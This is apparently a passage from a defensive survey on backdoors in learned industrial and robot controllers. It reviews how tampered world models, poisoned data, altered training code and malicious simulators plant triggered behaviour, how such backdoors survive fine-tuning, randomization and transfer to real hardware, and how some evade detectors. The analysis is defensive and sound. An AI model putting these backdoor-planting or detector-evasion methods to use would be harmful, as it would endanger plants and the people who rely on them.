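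Suppose the attacker wants the policy to open the tank's inflow valve fully. In one internal state, the altered model predicts that the tank will run empty unless the valve is fully open. The policy passes through that state while training on imagined futures, tries other actions and learns to open the valve. The training procedure works correctly, but the model's predictions are false. In normal operation the policy usually keeps to other states, so it rarely acts on what it learned in this one. When the trigger appears in the readings, the encoder produces that state whatever the real level is, and the policy opens the valve.

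A planner uses the world model's false predictions when it chooses an action. When the trigger is present, plans that begin with the target action score best, so the planner picks one of them.

The attacker doesn't need to know the operator's goal or reward, but must know how the operator will use the model. Riaño and colleagues had to alter the model differently for policies and for planners, and they don't claim that one alteration works for both.

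### What happened to the fresh controllers

The researchers used two families of world model, DreamerV3 for training policies and LeWorldModel for planning. The trigger in the main tests was a coloured patch in the simulated camera image. The table shows returns for policies (the maximum is 1,000 in these tasks) and success rates for planners.

| Use | Task | Untampered model: without → with trigger | Altered model: without → with trigger |
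|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | Walker walk | 940 → 940 | 961 → 42 |
| Trained policy | Cheetah run | 887 → 875 | 861 → 1 |
| Trained policy | Quadruped walk | 591 → 585 | 519 → 209 |
| Trained policy | Walker run | 579 → 540 | 445 → 40 |
| Planner | PushT | 96% → 94% | 82% → 1% |
| Planner | Reacher | 81% → 52% | 78% → 11% |
| Planner | TwoRoom | 87% → 87% | 87% → 29% |
| Planner | Cube | 68% → 60% | 67% → 25% |

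The untampered models are the matched clean controls, although they had been through clean fine-tuning and the altered ones had not. In most tasks the patch barely affected them, so the altered model caused the collapse. The exception is Reacher, a simulated arm, where the patch alone lowered an untampered model's performance by 29 points, so only part of the 67-point drop comes from the backdoor. With the patch present, the actions on all the untampered models were unrelated to the attacker's target.

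In the Walker run test, the operator had a different goal from the one the attacker prepared for. The attacker had altered the model using Walker walk, and the operator trained the same simulated body to run. Four of the six joints followed the target action, while the other two moved in the opposite direction, perhaps because that position suits running. The change of goal made the attacker's control less precise, but the return still fell from 445 to 40.

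Without the trigger, performance was close to normal in most tasks. The clearest loss was in Quadruped walk, where the return was 519, compared with 697 for a policy trained on an untampered model. An operator with only the altered model would have no reason to expect the higher return.

When the researchers showed the trigger to the Reacher planner for 100 steps in the middle of a run, the arm followed the target action during those steps, then returned to its task and completed it. A plant might not recover so easily, because removing the trigger would not undo damage such as a tank overflow. *TrojanWorld* (2026), a separate attack that also alters the world model and leaves the decision module unchanged, reports bad behaviour that continues after the trigger is gone.

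Riaño and colleagues ran every task in a simulator and used only visual triggers. They did not photograph a physical trigger with a real camera or test a controller that reads a few process sensors. With a very faint trigger, the altered Reacher model's clean success averaged only 45% and varied widely between runs, because the encoder could not separate triggered images from ordinary ones. These results suggest that an attacker might have the same difficulty with a controller that reads only three noisy tank sensors.

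### Whether clean fine-tuning repairs the world model

The operator can fine-tune the supplied world model on clean data before using it. Riaño and colleagues tested this and three other repairs. Fine-pruning deletes the least active units and then fine-tunes the rest. Neural attention distillation trains the model to imitate a briefly fine-tuned copy of itself. Adversarial neuron pruning deletes the units most sensitive to small disturbances.

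A step counted as hijacked if the trigger was present and the action pointed in nearly the same direction as the attacker's target, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

| Repair | Reacher planner: success without → with trigger | Hijacked steps | Walker policy: return without → with trigger | Hijacked steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% → 11% | 95% | 961 → 42 | 100% |
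| Clean fine-tuning | 81% → 8% | 39% | 946 → 24 | 100% |
| Fine-pruning, 10% of units | 82% → 7% | 39% | 947 → 42 | 100% |
| Neural attention distillation | 67% → 5% | 27% | 953 → 42 | 100% |
| Adversarial pruning, 20% | 77% → 5% | 62% | 920 → 22 | 0% |
| Adversarial pruning, 80% | 32% → 16% | 23% | 197 → 6 | 0% |

Clean fine-tuning cut the share of the planner's steps that were hijacked from 95% to 39%, but the arm still failed almost every time the trigger patch appeared. The patch itself caused some of those failures, since it lowered an untampered model's success rate by 29 points, but it lowered the fine-tuned model's by 73.

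After the operator fine-tuned the world model on clean data and trained a new policy on it, the policy got a return of 946, which looks healthy, but the trigger still hijacked every step. Riaño and colleagues explain that clean data never reach the part of the model that holds the false predictions. This is consistent with the earlier account of why fine-tuning leaves unused weights unchanged.

Deleting 20% of the units stopped the policy from taking the attacker's action, but its return with the trigger present was still only 22. An assessor who checked only for that action would have recorded a complete repair.

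The researchers then varied the strength of the fine-tuning, and gave an untampered Walker model the same treatment each time.

| Clean data | Learning rate | Altered model: without → with trigger | Untampered model: without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 0.0001 | 952 → 17 | 957 → 955 |
| Full set | 0.001 | 811 → 65 | 863 → 846 |
| Full set | 0.003 | 648 → 670 | 156 → 121 |
| Limited | 0.0001 | 964 → 49 | 957 → 954 |
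| Limited | 0.001 | 959 → 120 | 890 → 865 |
| Limited | 0.003 | 52 → 59 | 51 → 43 |

Only the highest learning rate closed the gap between triggered and clean returns. At that rate, the altered model's return with the full data set was about 650 to 670, roughly a third below its starting level. With limited data, the model could hardly walk.

The 650 figure is doubtful. The same treatment left the untampered model at 156, and there is no obvious reason why a tampered model should do four times better. Training at that learning rate was probably unstable, and the researchers report single figures with no spread. The experiment supports the general point that strong fine-tuning can remove the backdoor with a large loss of performance, but it doesn't establish which learning rate an operator should use.

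### Checks before and during service

Before using a downloaded world model, a careful operator would check how well it reproduces clean observations and predicts the next one. Riaño and colleagues ran these checks on four altered models and seven independently trained clean ones. Three of the altered models fell within the normal range on every measure, and the fourth was clearly outside it. Four models are too few to estimate how often an attacker would succeed, but an attacker can discard the failures and release a model that passes.

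Another result suggests a more demanding check, though the researchers didn't propose it as one. When the policy imagined 5 steps ahead, its clean return was 926 with the altered model and 929 with an untampered one. At 25 steps, the returns were 659 and 899. False predictions probably spread further through longer imagined futures, so training a trial policy with a longer horizon might expose a poor alteration. The operator would need an untampered model for comparison, and an attacker who expected the test could weaken the alteration.

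Riaño and colleagues also tested detectors that look for the trigger while the controller is running. One detector, STRIP, blends each incoming image with several clean ones and checks whether the planner's action stays the same, which suggests that a trigger is controlling it. They score detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. STRIP scored 1.00 on the patch and 0.72 on a fainter trigger spread over the whole image. A version that examined the encoder's output scored 1.00 on both. When the researchers altered the model to evade that version, its score fell to 0.49, and the altered model still hijacked 96% of triggered episodes.

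They also adapted DECREE, a method that scans the model itself for a hidden target. It separated altered from clean models when the defender already knew which internal state the attacker had chosen. Without that knowledge, the scores of the two groups overlapped.

The valve needs a command at every step and a detector doesn't supply one, so an alarm is useful only if another controller, such as the old PID loop, can take over.

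The other option is to compare the model's predictions with what the plant then does. Riaño and colleagues call this promising, but point out that the comparison is possible only after the first bad action. That matters less in a slow process like the tank, where the level takes ten seconds to get 5 cm too high after the valve opens fully. The comparison should use the measured level, not the model's internal states. The altered encoder turns every triggered reading into the same state, and the model predicts that the process will stay there, so the internal states could agree even when the prediction is wrong.

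### Tampered data and an honest world model

The vendor's world model can be sound and still pass on a backdoor if someone has tampered with the data the operator feeds into it. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) considers a firm that sells recordings of robots at work. The recordings look safe, and a policy trained directly on them would be safe, but small changes to the images make a world model predict false futures when it starts from those images.

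The researchers altered 5% of the starting images for a simple simulated navigation task and trained policies inside the model. These policies shifted strongly towards the attacker's action when the trigger was in view, but otherwise performed as well as policies trained on untouched images. Screening purchased data for dangerous behaviour would miss this attack, because the dangerous behaviour appears only in what the model generates.

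The attack worked less well on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a much larger model that generates robot videos from written instructions. Averaged over nine dangerous objects, it produced the harmful video 42% of the time when the camera angle was unfamiliar and the instruction vague, and 4% when the angle was familiar and the instruction specific. Operators therefore gain some protection by staying close to the conditions the world model trained on. The generated videos were also too flawed to train a robot policy, so this test shows only a possible route to compromising one. The attacker needed full access to the world model in both tests, which is realistic for published models but less so for a vendor's private one.

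On-site fine-tuning has the same weakness if an intruder can reach the plant's data logger. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, pretrained world models on clean data and then fine-tuned them on 5,000 recorded steps, up to a tenth of which an attacker had changed. Control performance fell by 4% to 25% across twelve simulated tasks. A detector that tracked prediction errors performed at about chance level on the two tasks reported. Collecting more data weakened the attack but did not eliminate it. The attack has no trigger, so it is sabotage rather than a backdoor, but it undermines the assumption that the operator's own data are clean.

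Nobody has measured what happens to these attacks over several rounds of updating. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists repeated cycles as untested for both Hu and colleagues' attack and TrojanWorld. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a system may store the result of an attack as legitimate experience and learn from it again. An operator who retrains every year on the controller's own logs would be exposed to this risk.

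### Altered training code

Some operators build both the policy and the simulator but run the training with a supplier's software. Vyas and colleagues, whose attack on finished weights was described earlier, also built TrojanentRL, which hides in the rollout buffer, the part of a training program that stores the policy's recent experience until the learning algorithm uses it. The altered buffer occasionally changes a stored observation and its reward, so the algorithm trains the policy to prefer the target action when the trigger is present. The attack works even when the simulator, the network and the starting weights are all clean.

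They trained policies with the altered buffer on six Atari games:

| Game | Triggered actions that matched the target | Score lost when triggered | Clean score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Breakout | 30% | 41% | 98% |
| Q*bert | 31% | 71% | 90% |
| Space Invaders | 23% | 78% | 98% |
| Seaquest | 97% | 99% | 76% |
| Beam Rider | 100% | 92% | 91% |

In three games the attacker had little control over the policy's actions. Breakout has only four moves, so a policy that picked at random would match the target action about 25% of the time. The policy still lost much of its score in those games when the trigger appeared.

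Vyas and colleagues state that the backdoor survives full retraining and withstands every defence based on retraining or fine-tuning. They did not measure this, and their tests of BIRD and SHINE did not include TrojanentRL. Their claim depends on the user retraining with the same code, which would plant the backdoor again. That is a fair inference, since the six policies show what the code does in a training run. But it describes reinfection and does not establish whether the backdoor would persist if the operator switched to clean code.

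Switching to clean training code might work well. Vyas and colleagues liken the resulting policy to one attacked with TrojDRL, and BIRD and SHINE largely repaired such policies. Nobody has tried those defences with clean code on a TrojanentRL policy. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) makes a related point about image classifiers and similar models. An attack that corrupts the training calculation can act again at every new task, but it stops working if the training code is clean.

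*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) had already shown that altered code could plant backdoors in image classifiers even though the attacker never saw the training data or the finished weights. As a defence, it proposed comparing the program's computation with a trusted version. An operator could similarly check a rollout buffer by recording the experience the simulator produces and comparing it with what the learning algorithm receives. The comparison should cover the whole run, because the buffer changes very few records and a sample would probably miss them.

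Attackers have compromised widely used training software. On 30 April 2026, the maintainers of PyTorch Lightning, a popular library for training neural networks, announced that one or more releases contained malicious code. Their notice, which appears in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), describes code that seemed designed to steal credentials and does not mention altered models. Stolen credentials could still give an attacker access to a developer's stored weights. *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the hidden code ran as soon as a developer imported the library, and that the maintainers quickly removed the release. An operator that kept training on an older version it had already reviewed, instead of updating automatically, would have avoided the malicious code.

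## Whether domain randomization and the move from simulator to plant remove a backdoor

Domain randomization varies a simulator's physics, sensor noise or appearance during training so that the policy still works when the real site differs from the simulator. Developers often use it before sim-to-real transfer, which means running a policy trained in simulation on real equipment. Both steps seem as if they should disturb a backdoor, because a policy trained on thousands of slightly different tanks should depend less on one exact pattern of readings, and real sensors are noisier than simulated ones.

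The effect of domain randomization on a backdoor depends on whether the vendor applies it before delivery, when the backdoor may not exist yet, or the operator applies it while adapting a policy that may already contain one. Moving the policy from simulator to plant involves no training, so it can change the signals the policy receives but not its weights.

### Randomization by the vendor

The vendor's randomization does nothing against a backdoor added to the finished file, as in the InfrectroRL attack, because training is already over. If the tampering happens during training, randomization can make the backdoor more robust, since the policy learns the trigger under many conditions. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, measured this on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot whose policy had trained in a simulator. Their backdoor worked in 83.5% of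 trials on the real robot, compared with 56.7% when they left out the random changes to the trigger's size and appearance during training.

Domain randomization that the attacker doesn't control could weaken a backdoor if it happened to produce the trigger while the simulator rewarded the correct action, because the policy would then get conflicting training signals. An attacker who runs the training can avoid that conflict, but one who only slipped altered records into the vendor's data might not be able to.

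On-site fine-tuning barely changes a well-randomized policy, because the policy already works at the new site. This is a problem for an operator who relies on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. A vendor's statement that it randomized heavily is therefore good evidence that the policy will transfer, but no evidence that it is free of backdoors.

### Daze, a backdoor planted by the simulator

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Daze, an attack hidden in the simulator. The developer using the simulator chooses the task, the reward and the learning algorithm, and Daze neither changes the rewards nor needs to know them.

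The tampered simulator shows the policy the trigger at rare moments. If the policy responds with the target action, the run continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones, which usually go badly. On the tank, the valve would move at random for a while and the level would drift. The policy learns that the target action is the safe response to the trigger. Someone checking the reward calculation would find nothing wrong, because the rewards are correct for what happened.

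The researchers tested two robot tasks. In the intersection task, a TurtleBot2 had to wait for another robot before crossing, and the target action was to accelerate. In the waiter task, a Fetch robot carried a ball on a plate to a table, and the target action was to accelerate while turning sharply. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of triggered observations for which the policy's command came within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1. In simulation, ASR was 92.3% for the intersection task and 93.2% for the waiter task. Without the trigger, returns were 5% and 11% below those of untampered policies, and the 11% gap was well within the variation between training runs.

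Rathbun and colleagues then ran the tampered policies on real robots with real depth cameras and no further training. With the trigger object hanging in view, the TurtleBot drove into the other robot, and the Fetch spun left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. They describe this as the first reinforcement-learning backdoor to transfer from a simulator to real robots.

The hardware evidence is limited to videos and velocity records from two runs per task. There is no hardware ASR, so the 92.3% and 93.2% apply only to the simulator, and the velocity records lack a matched clean control. The researchers also made the transfer easier by building rooms nearly the same size as the simulated ones, with plain walls to keep out background objects, and by varying the trigger slightly during training. The runs show that a backdoor can transfer from a simulator to a robot, but not how often it would do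 so at a site that nobody had arranged to match the simulator.

Rathbun and colleagues point out that this tampering resembles ordinary domain randomization. Legitimate simulators also add sensor faults, noise and random changes to actions, and a malicious developer could hide the trigger and the random actions among them. Daze interfered with about 3% of the training steps in the two robot tasks, and someone running hundreds of simulations in parallel is unlikely to spot that by eye.

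Honest domain randomization disturbs the policy regardless of what the policy has just done, whereas Daze disturbs it after it has declined the target action. An assessor could look for this difference by logging every action that the policy requests and every action that the simulator carries out, then checking whether the simulator's substitutions depend on the preceding request. The researchers expect that finding such correlations without many false alarms will be difficult. As an immediate precaution, they recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect.

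Daze matters to operators as well as vendors, because an operator who adapts a clean policy in a tampered simulator could plant a backdoor during the step meant to remove any.

### What the operator's randomization reaches

Varying the physics does little to remove a backdoor whose trigger is a set of sensor values. Xu and Tran randomized a motor's inertia and two of its electrical constants by up to 5% when they trained their cart-pole controller, drawing new values for each episode. The equivalent for the tank would be to vary its cross-section and valve speed. The level would respond a little faster or slower, but a competent policy would still hold it at 2 m with 10 litres a second flowing in and out. The three readings would stay close to normal, so a trigger elsewhere in their range would never appear.

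Physics randomization might still weaken a backdoor indirectly, because training changes a policy more if it performs badly on the varied tanks. That would not help if the backdoor uses units that stay inactive on all those tanks.

Varying the sensor values themselves could produce the trigger by chance. Suppose the trigger requires each of the tank's three readings to fall within a window covering 1% of the range over which the operator randomizes it. If the values are independent and spread evenly, the chance of a hit is

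0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million draws. The table shows what this means for a run of ten million training steps.

| Trigger and randomization | Expected encounters |
|---|---|
| Three sensors, fresh values at every step | 10 steps |
| The same, but the pattern must last two steps | 0.00001 |
| Three sensors, one set of offsets per 1,000-step episode | 0.01 episodes |
| One sensor, fresh values at every step | 100,000 steps |
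| Any trigger outside the randomized range | 0 |

If the offsets are drawn once per episode, ten million steps contain only 10,000 draws, so 99 out of 100 training runs would never include the trigger. Drawing new noise at every step works better against a momentary trigger, but it is almost useless against one that has to persist, because each new draw destroys the pattern.

Even ten hits is a generous estimate, because it assumes that developers spread sensor values evenly over a wide range, and few do. They usually add small errors to the true reading. If the level is 2 m and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, a trigger that needs a reading of 2.3 m lies 30 standard deviations away and will not occur. *UNIDOOR* (2025), which attacked simulated control tasks, mostly used a single reading at an extreme value as the trigger. Evenly spread values that covered the extreme would hit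 such a trigger easily, but ordinary noise almost never would.

Widening the ranges covers more possible triggers but samples each one less often. If the operator doubles all three ranges, a window of the same physical size takes up half as much of each, and the expected number of hits falls from ten to 1.25.

Wide randomization can also spoil the controller. Xu and Tran tried all their trained controllers on the laboratory cart, and only the one trained with three parameters randomized by 5% worked. The controllers trained without randomization, with four parameters varied by 10%, or with every physical parameter varied by 10% all failed. Xu and Tran treat this as evidence from a limited set of tests, and they varied physics instead of sensor values. But an operator who randomizes widely to catch a backdoor should expect to lose some performance.

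### Why a few hits may not remove the backdoor

In one of the ten hits, the readings match the trigger for a single step, say one second, and the policy opens the inflow valve fully. The tank gains an extra 10 litres and the level rises 5 mm. A reward based on the level would hardly change, and ordinary variation between episodes could easily hide the difference, so the operator's training may do little to correct the policy's response to the trigger.

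A fixed offset that lasts a whole episode may not give a clearer training signal. Once the valve opens, the inflow reading jumps from 10 to 20 litres a second and leaves its narrow window, so the trigger may vanish almost immediately. Training on known correct actions is more promising, because even a single step then gives a large error.

The size of the correction also matters. Suppose the backdoor runs through a unit that is silent on clean data, with a weight of 1, and the operator uses the Adam optimizer with its standard settings and a learning rate of 0.0001. A single isolated hit would move that weight by about 32 times the learning rate, or 0.003, spread over the following steps. Ten hits would move it by about 0.03 if they all pushed the same way. A path made of many weights could change more, since the weights all move together, so ten hits might be enough to remove the backdoor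 in some networks. Plain gradient descent would usually change the weights far less, because a hit is only one example in a batch of perhaps several hundred.

If the trigger appears only for single steps among randomly jumping readings, a policy with memory may learn to ignore it in those conditions but still respond to it when the readings are steady.

*BACKDOORL* (2021) reports a similar problem in simulated two-player games. Retraining tampered policies on 1,000 normal episodes helped only a little, and training for longer did not help more. The researchers suspected that the policies could not forget the losing behaviour because the trigger seldom occurs in normal play. Liu and colleagues, whose SCAB attack works through a malicious training partner, likewise compare clean fine-tuning to lowering the share of triggered examples in the training data, which weakens what the policy learned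 without contradicting it.

### What happens when real signals replace simulated ones

A backdoor that survives training could still fail on site if the trigger looks different to real sensors. One reason it may look different is that an attacker can seldom control everything a robot senses. Huang and colleagues studied this problem with a TurtleBot3 that steered using a camera and a lidar (a laser distance sensor). The attacker could place a printed patch on the floor for the camera to see, but could not affect the lidar readings, which changed with every route.

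The policies were trained in a simulator with two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and tested on the real robot. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the robot carried out the target behaviour after the patch came into view. Clean success is the share of trials without the patch in which the robot reached its goal.

| Attack | ASR, PPO | Clean success, PPO | ASR, TRPO | Clean success, TRPO |
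|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.1% | – | 93.4% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 88.7% | 11.9% | 87.9% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 82.5% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 87.3% | 46.5% | 88.2% |
| DGBA (new) | 83.5% | 89.1% | 76.3% | 90.7% |

The three earlier attacks worked in 12% to 57% of trials, although other studies had reported high success rates for them in simulation. DGBA, the study's own attack, trains the policy on a family of patches instead of one. When it used a single fixed patch, its success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4%.

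Huang and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate the uncontrolled lidar as the cause of the earlier attacks' weaker results, although they conclude that it was. They did not compare the same policies with the lidar held constant, and they compared the attacks only on the real robot. Rathbun and colleagues' tests suggest that the type of command a policy gives could also explain the results. In four simulated Atari games, where a policy chooses from a few moves, SleeperNets had an ASR of 100% and TrojDRL between 88% and 99%. In three simulated tasks with continuous commands, an adapted SleeperNets had an ASR of 0% to 8% and an adapted TrojDRL 20% to 66%. The TurtleBot3 also takes continuous commands, so these attacks might have done badly on it even in a simulator.

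Huang and colleagues also give no trial counts and tested only one type of robot. They don't report how often an untampered robot facing the patch showed the target behaviours, even though one of those behaviours was driving straight ahead, which an untampered robot does too. The study gives good reason to think that an attack designed without real sensors in mind will often fail on a real robot, but less reason to rely on such failures, because an attack designed to account for real sensors succeeded most of the time.

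The kind of sensor that reads the trigger may matter more than whether the signal is real or simulated. *State Backdoor* (2026) tests backdoors in five models that control a low-cost arm, the SO-101, and compares triggers seen by the camera with a trigger in the arm's own starting position. The camera triggers had an attack success rate of 36% to 76% on the real arm, against 80% to 89% in most simulated tasks. The starting-position trigger reached 90% to 98% on the real arm. The paper attributes the difference to camera images drifting away from the training conditions, while the arm's measurement of its own joints is stable.

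That comparison is limited because the researchers trained the real arm's models on real recordings, so no policy moved from simulator to hardware. They also counted every failed run as a successful attack, and some of the tampered models failed about a fifth of their runs without any trigger. The result is still a concern for process plants because a level transmitter delivers one fairly accurate number, which makes it more like a joint sensor than a camera. The difficulties that camera triggers have in the real world may therefore not protect a tank.

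Backdoors also survived fine-tuning on industrial arms, as INFUSE did on laboratory arms. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, tested a FANUC arm and an xArm on sorting and boxing tasks. Everyday workshop objects served as triggers and made the arms drop a part in 80 to 100% of triggered runs. After fine-tuning on three increasing amounts of clean data, the attack still worked in 4, 4 and 3 of 5 runs, and the arm never completed its task with the trigger in view. The policies learned from demonstrations on real equipment, so these experiments didn't involve a simulator either. Five runs per setting are too few to tell whether the extra data helped.

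### Sensor noise, filters and calibration

Small amounts of noise do not seem to stop a backdoor. Gong and colleagues, who fine-tuned the BAFFLE robot and driving policies, also tested whether noise on the triggered readings prevented activation. Across 36 policies, the trigger reduced the return by 31.0% on average without noise and by 30.4% with it. Individual policies varied more, with the reduction shrinking from 34.7% to 15.9% in one and growing from 59.0% to 72.9% in another.

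Larger errors may matter a great deal. *TooBadRL* (2025) added random errors of increasing size while choosing the trigger's value, then scored each attack on a combination of ASR and clean performance, where 1 is best. In four simulated tasks, the score was 0.97 to 1.00 without errors and 0.96 to 0.97 with errors of up to 0.01. It fell to 0.83 to 0.86 at 0.05, and in several tasks to around 0.2 or lower at 0.10. This is the closest thing in the literature to a dose-response curve, but it varies the attacker's imprecision instead of the plant's noise or the operator's randomization. RL-Sanitization, a defence that projects observations onto patterns typical of normal operation, lowered the score by less than 6%.

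An attacker can allow for noise by making the policy respond to a broader pattern, but then ordinary events may also set off the backdoor. In *StepTrigger*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) used the feel of rough ground underfoot as the trigger for a backdoor in a simulated four-legged robot. Starting, stopping and bumping into walls produce similar pressure signals, so they trained the robot's planner to tell these apart from the trigger. The planner responded to 76% of triggers and ignored 92.5% of harmless events. They tested it on prepared examples, not while it was controlling the robot. On a plant, a backdoor that missed a quarter of its triggers could still do harm, but operators would have a chance to notice it if it also reacted to some harmless disturbances.

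A filter's effect on a trigger depends on how long the trigger lasts. Suppose the control system smooths the tank's readings by moving the smoothed value a tenth of the way towards the new measurement every second. A one-second spike reaches the policy at a tenth of its height, which would probably spoil a momentary trigger. A sustained change reaches 99% of its size after 44 seconds, so the filter only delays a slow trigger.

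A filter on the policy's output works the same way. Xu and Tran used one to stop their controller from shaking the cart apart. At each 0.01-second step, it passed on a thirtieth of any change in the command. A target action would have almost no effect if it lasted one step, but would reach 63% of its full strength if it lasted 0.3 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues used a different filter for camera systems, masking suspicious areas of the image outside the task before passing it to the policy. This reduced the attack to 1 of 5 triggered runs on the sorting task, and the arm reportedly completed its task in 5 of 5. If these are the same five runs, the arm must have recovered from an attack, so the result needs repeating. The filter also fails if the trigger is on the workpiece, as the researchers acknowledge. The tank's policy has no background to mask, because it needs all three readings.

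Calibration errors can disable a trigger without removing the backdoor, so a trigger that fails on site may work later if the instruments change. Suppose the trigger requires the level reading to fall within a 3 cm window, and the real transmitter reads 4 cm too high. An attacker who brings the tank to the planned level then misses the window every time. If a technician corrects the transmitter three months later, the trigger starts to work with no change to the policy. An attacker who can write values into the control system avoids this problem by setting the reading directly.

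### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to vary the strength of domain randomization during adaptation and measure how much of a backdoor remains. Besides *TooBadRL*, two studies come close. One of them, *PolicyCleanse* (2022), varied the number of randomized environments used to search a policy for a backdoor, and found every backdoor when it used three or more. This measures detection, not how much of a backdoor survives adaptation.

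*Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how common training techniques affect backdoors in reinforcement learning across 14,664 cases, but did not test domain randomization. Most techniques weakened the attacks. However, sharpness-aware minimization, which other researchers have proposed as a defence for image classifiers, raised the average attack success rate on robot tasks from 17.8% to 32.6% when the attacker added the backdoor to a policy already trained with it. It would therefore be risky to guess how domain randomization affects a backdoor without testing it.

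The missing experiment would be affordable on a simulated tank, because the policy is small. Researchers would start from a tampered policy and an untampered one, and adapt copies of both for the same number of steps under different kinds of randomization:

- none, as the baseline for ordinary fine-tuning
- physics only, at four strengths
- fresh sensor noise at every step, at four strengths
- sensor offsets that stay fixed for an episode, at four strengths

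With 13 settings, three triggers (one inside the normal operating range, one at its edge and one outside the randomized range) and five repeats, the tampered policies need 195 training runs and the matched clean controls another 65. For each run the researchers would record how often the trigger occurred during training. Afterwards they would measure how far the trigger still moved the valve, how the tank level changed, and how well the policy controlled the tank without the trigger.

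Recording which runs hit the trigger would separate the possible explanations. If persistence falls only in those runs, randomization works by exposing the policy to the trigger by chance, and the arithmetic above predicts how much randomization an operator needs. If physics randomization alone weakens the backdoor, the cause is the larger change in the weights, and a longer run or a higher learning rate might work as well.

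A few of the settings would then have to be tested on a physical tank with ordinary transmitters and filters, before and after recalibration. About 100 triggered runs per setting would give a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points for a success rate near 50%.

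## Choosing how much of the supplied controller to keep, and testing the result

An operator who buys a pretrained policy can keep all, part, or none of it. Keeping more saves data and time but preserves more of whatever the vendor's weights contain. The table orders seven choices by how much vendor-trained material remains. Its data and time entries are rough estimates for a small process controller like the tank's. A robot model with billions of weights would need far more computing.

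| Choice | Data and time | Expected effect on a backdoor | Risk to normal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as delivered | Logs for an acceptance test; no training | None | Low if the site matches the vendor's simulator, high otherwise |
| Train only the last layers | Days of logs; under a day of training | Small | Low |
| Add light adapters | Days to weeks of logs; about a day | Small | Low |
| Full fine-tuning | Weeks of logs, including start-ups and shutdowns; days | Anything from almost none to a large reduction | Moderate, mainly in rare states |
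| Strong fine-tuning with pruning | Months of logs, plus separate tests of rare states; weeks | Often weakens it, sometimes removes it | High |
| Copy the behaviour into a new small network | Months of trusted logs, including upsets; weeks | Probably removes an ordinary backdoor | Moderate, higher outside the logged conditions |
| Train from scratch with trusted tools | A trusted simulator or years of logs; months | Removes anything in the supplied weights | High until commissioning is complete |

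None of these choices requires a long shutdown, because training can run on recorded data while the old controller keeps running the plant. Loading the new file and checking its connections stops the plant for perhaps a few hours, which engineers can usually fit into planned maintenance. The wait before the new controller may act on its own is much longer. Operators at ENEOS spent six months checking recommendations, and a plant that copies a policy or trains one from scratch should plan for something similar.

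A backdoor needs one part of the network to detect the trigger and another to turn that detection into the target action. Training only the last layers leaves the detecting part unchanged and may not disturb the part that produces the action. An adapter is a small set of new weights that engineers train while keeping the vendor's weights frozen. Switching the adapter off restores the vendor's original policy, including any backdoor.

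Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but Zhou and colleagues' robot backdoor survived it because they had placed it in weights that fine-tuning changes little. Fine-pruning, which also removes seldom-used units, isn't dependable either, and it failed against the robot-arm backdoor in *State Backdoor*. Pruning can also delete units the controller needs when a pump stops. Fine-tuning strong enough to remove the backdoor from a supplied world model reduced the model's performance by about a third.

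A tank policy might train from scratch in hours on one computer, so the main obstacles are getting a trustworthy simulator and spending months on commissioning. Research on repairing policies often assumes that the defender lacks the resources to train from scratch, which is true for a robot model with seven billion weights. An operator with good logs but no trustworthy simulator can instead train a new policy to copy the vendor's, keeping its behaviour but not its weights.

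### Copying the behaviour into a new network

To copy a policy, the operator runs it on recorded readings, saves the command it gives for each one, and trains a new network to give the same commands. Researchers call this distillation, with the supplied policy as the teacher and the new network as the student. It requires only the teacher's commands, so the operator can do it without access to the policy's internals, if the contract allows it.

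The student starts without the backdoor and learns only what the teacher does on the inputs in the training data. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, the teacher never produces the target action for the student to copy. Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has the backdoor, so it has to remove it.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, tested this on image classifiers. They gave four teacher models different kinds of backdoor, each with an artificial trigger, and trained student models on the teachers' answers to clean photographs. The triggers worked on the teachers 97.7% to nearly 100% of the time, and on the students 0.1% to 0.8% of the time. The students' ordinary accuracy was close to that of a student with an untampered teacher.

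They then designed a backdoor to survive copying. Its trigger is a pattern that 3% to 5% of ordinary photographs already contain, so the student is trained on the trigger together with the attacker's answer even when the copying data are clean. The backdoor worked on 96% to 97% of triggered images after copying into the same kind of student. It never worked when the copying data contained no photographs from the attacker's target class.

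This second kind of backdoor would be harder to hide in a controller. If the trigger occurred in 3% of normal readings, the tank's policy would open the inflow valve fully for about 43 minutes a day, and commissioning engineers would notice. They might miss a gentler target action, such as holding the level slightly high. The operator can look for such an action by comparing the teacher's commands with what the old controller or human operators did in the same logged conditions.

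No published experiment appears to have copied a backdoored control policy into a fresh network using only clean inputs. The closest is in *TMT* (2026), a study of backdoors in robot models. Its student started from the backdoored weights and was trained to give the teacher's clean action on matching pairs of observations, one with the trigger and one without. With the trigger present, success rose from below 1% to between 92% and 96% for three attacks, and clean success changed by at most 2.2 points. But an operator would need to know the trigger to produce those pairs. The result shows that a robot policy can unlearn a known backdoor, but it provides little evidence about copying on clean inputs.

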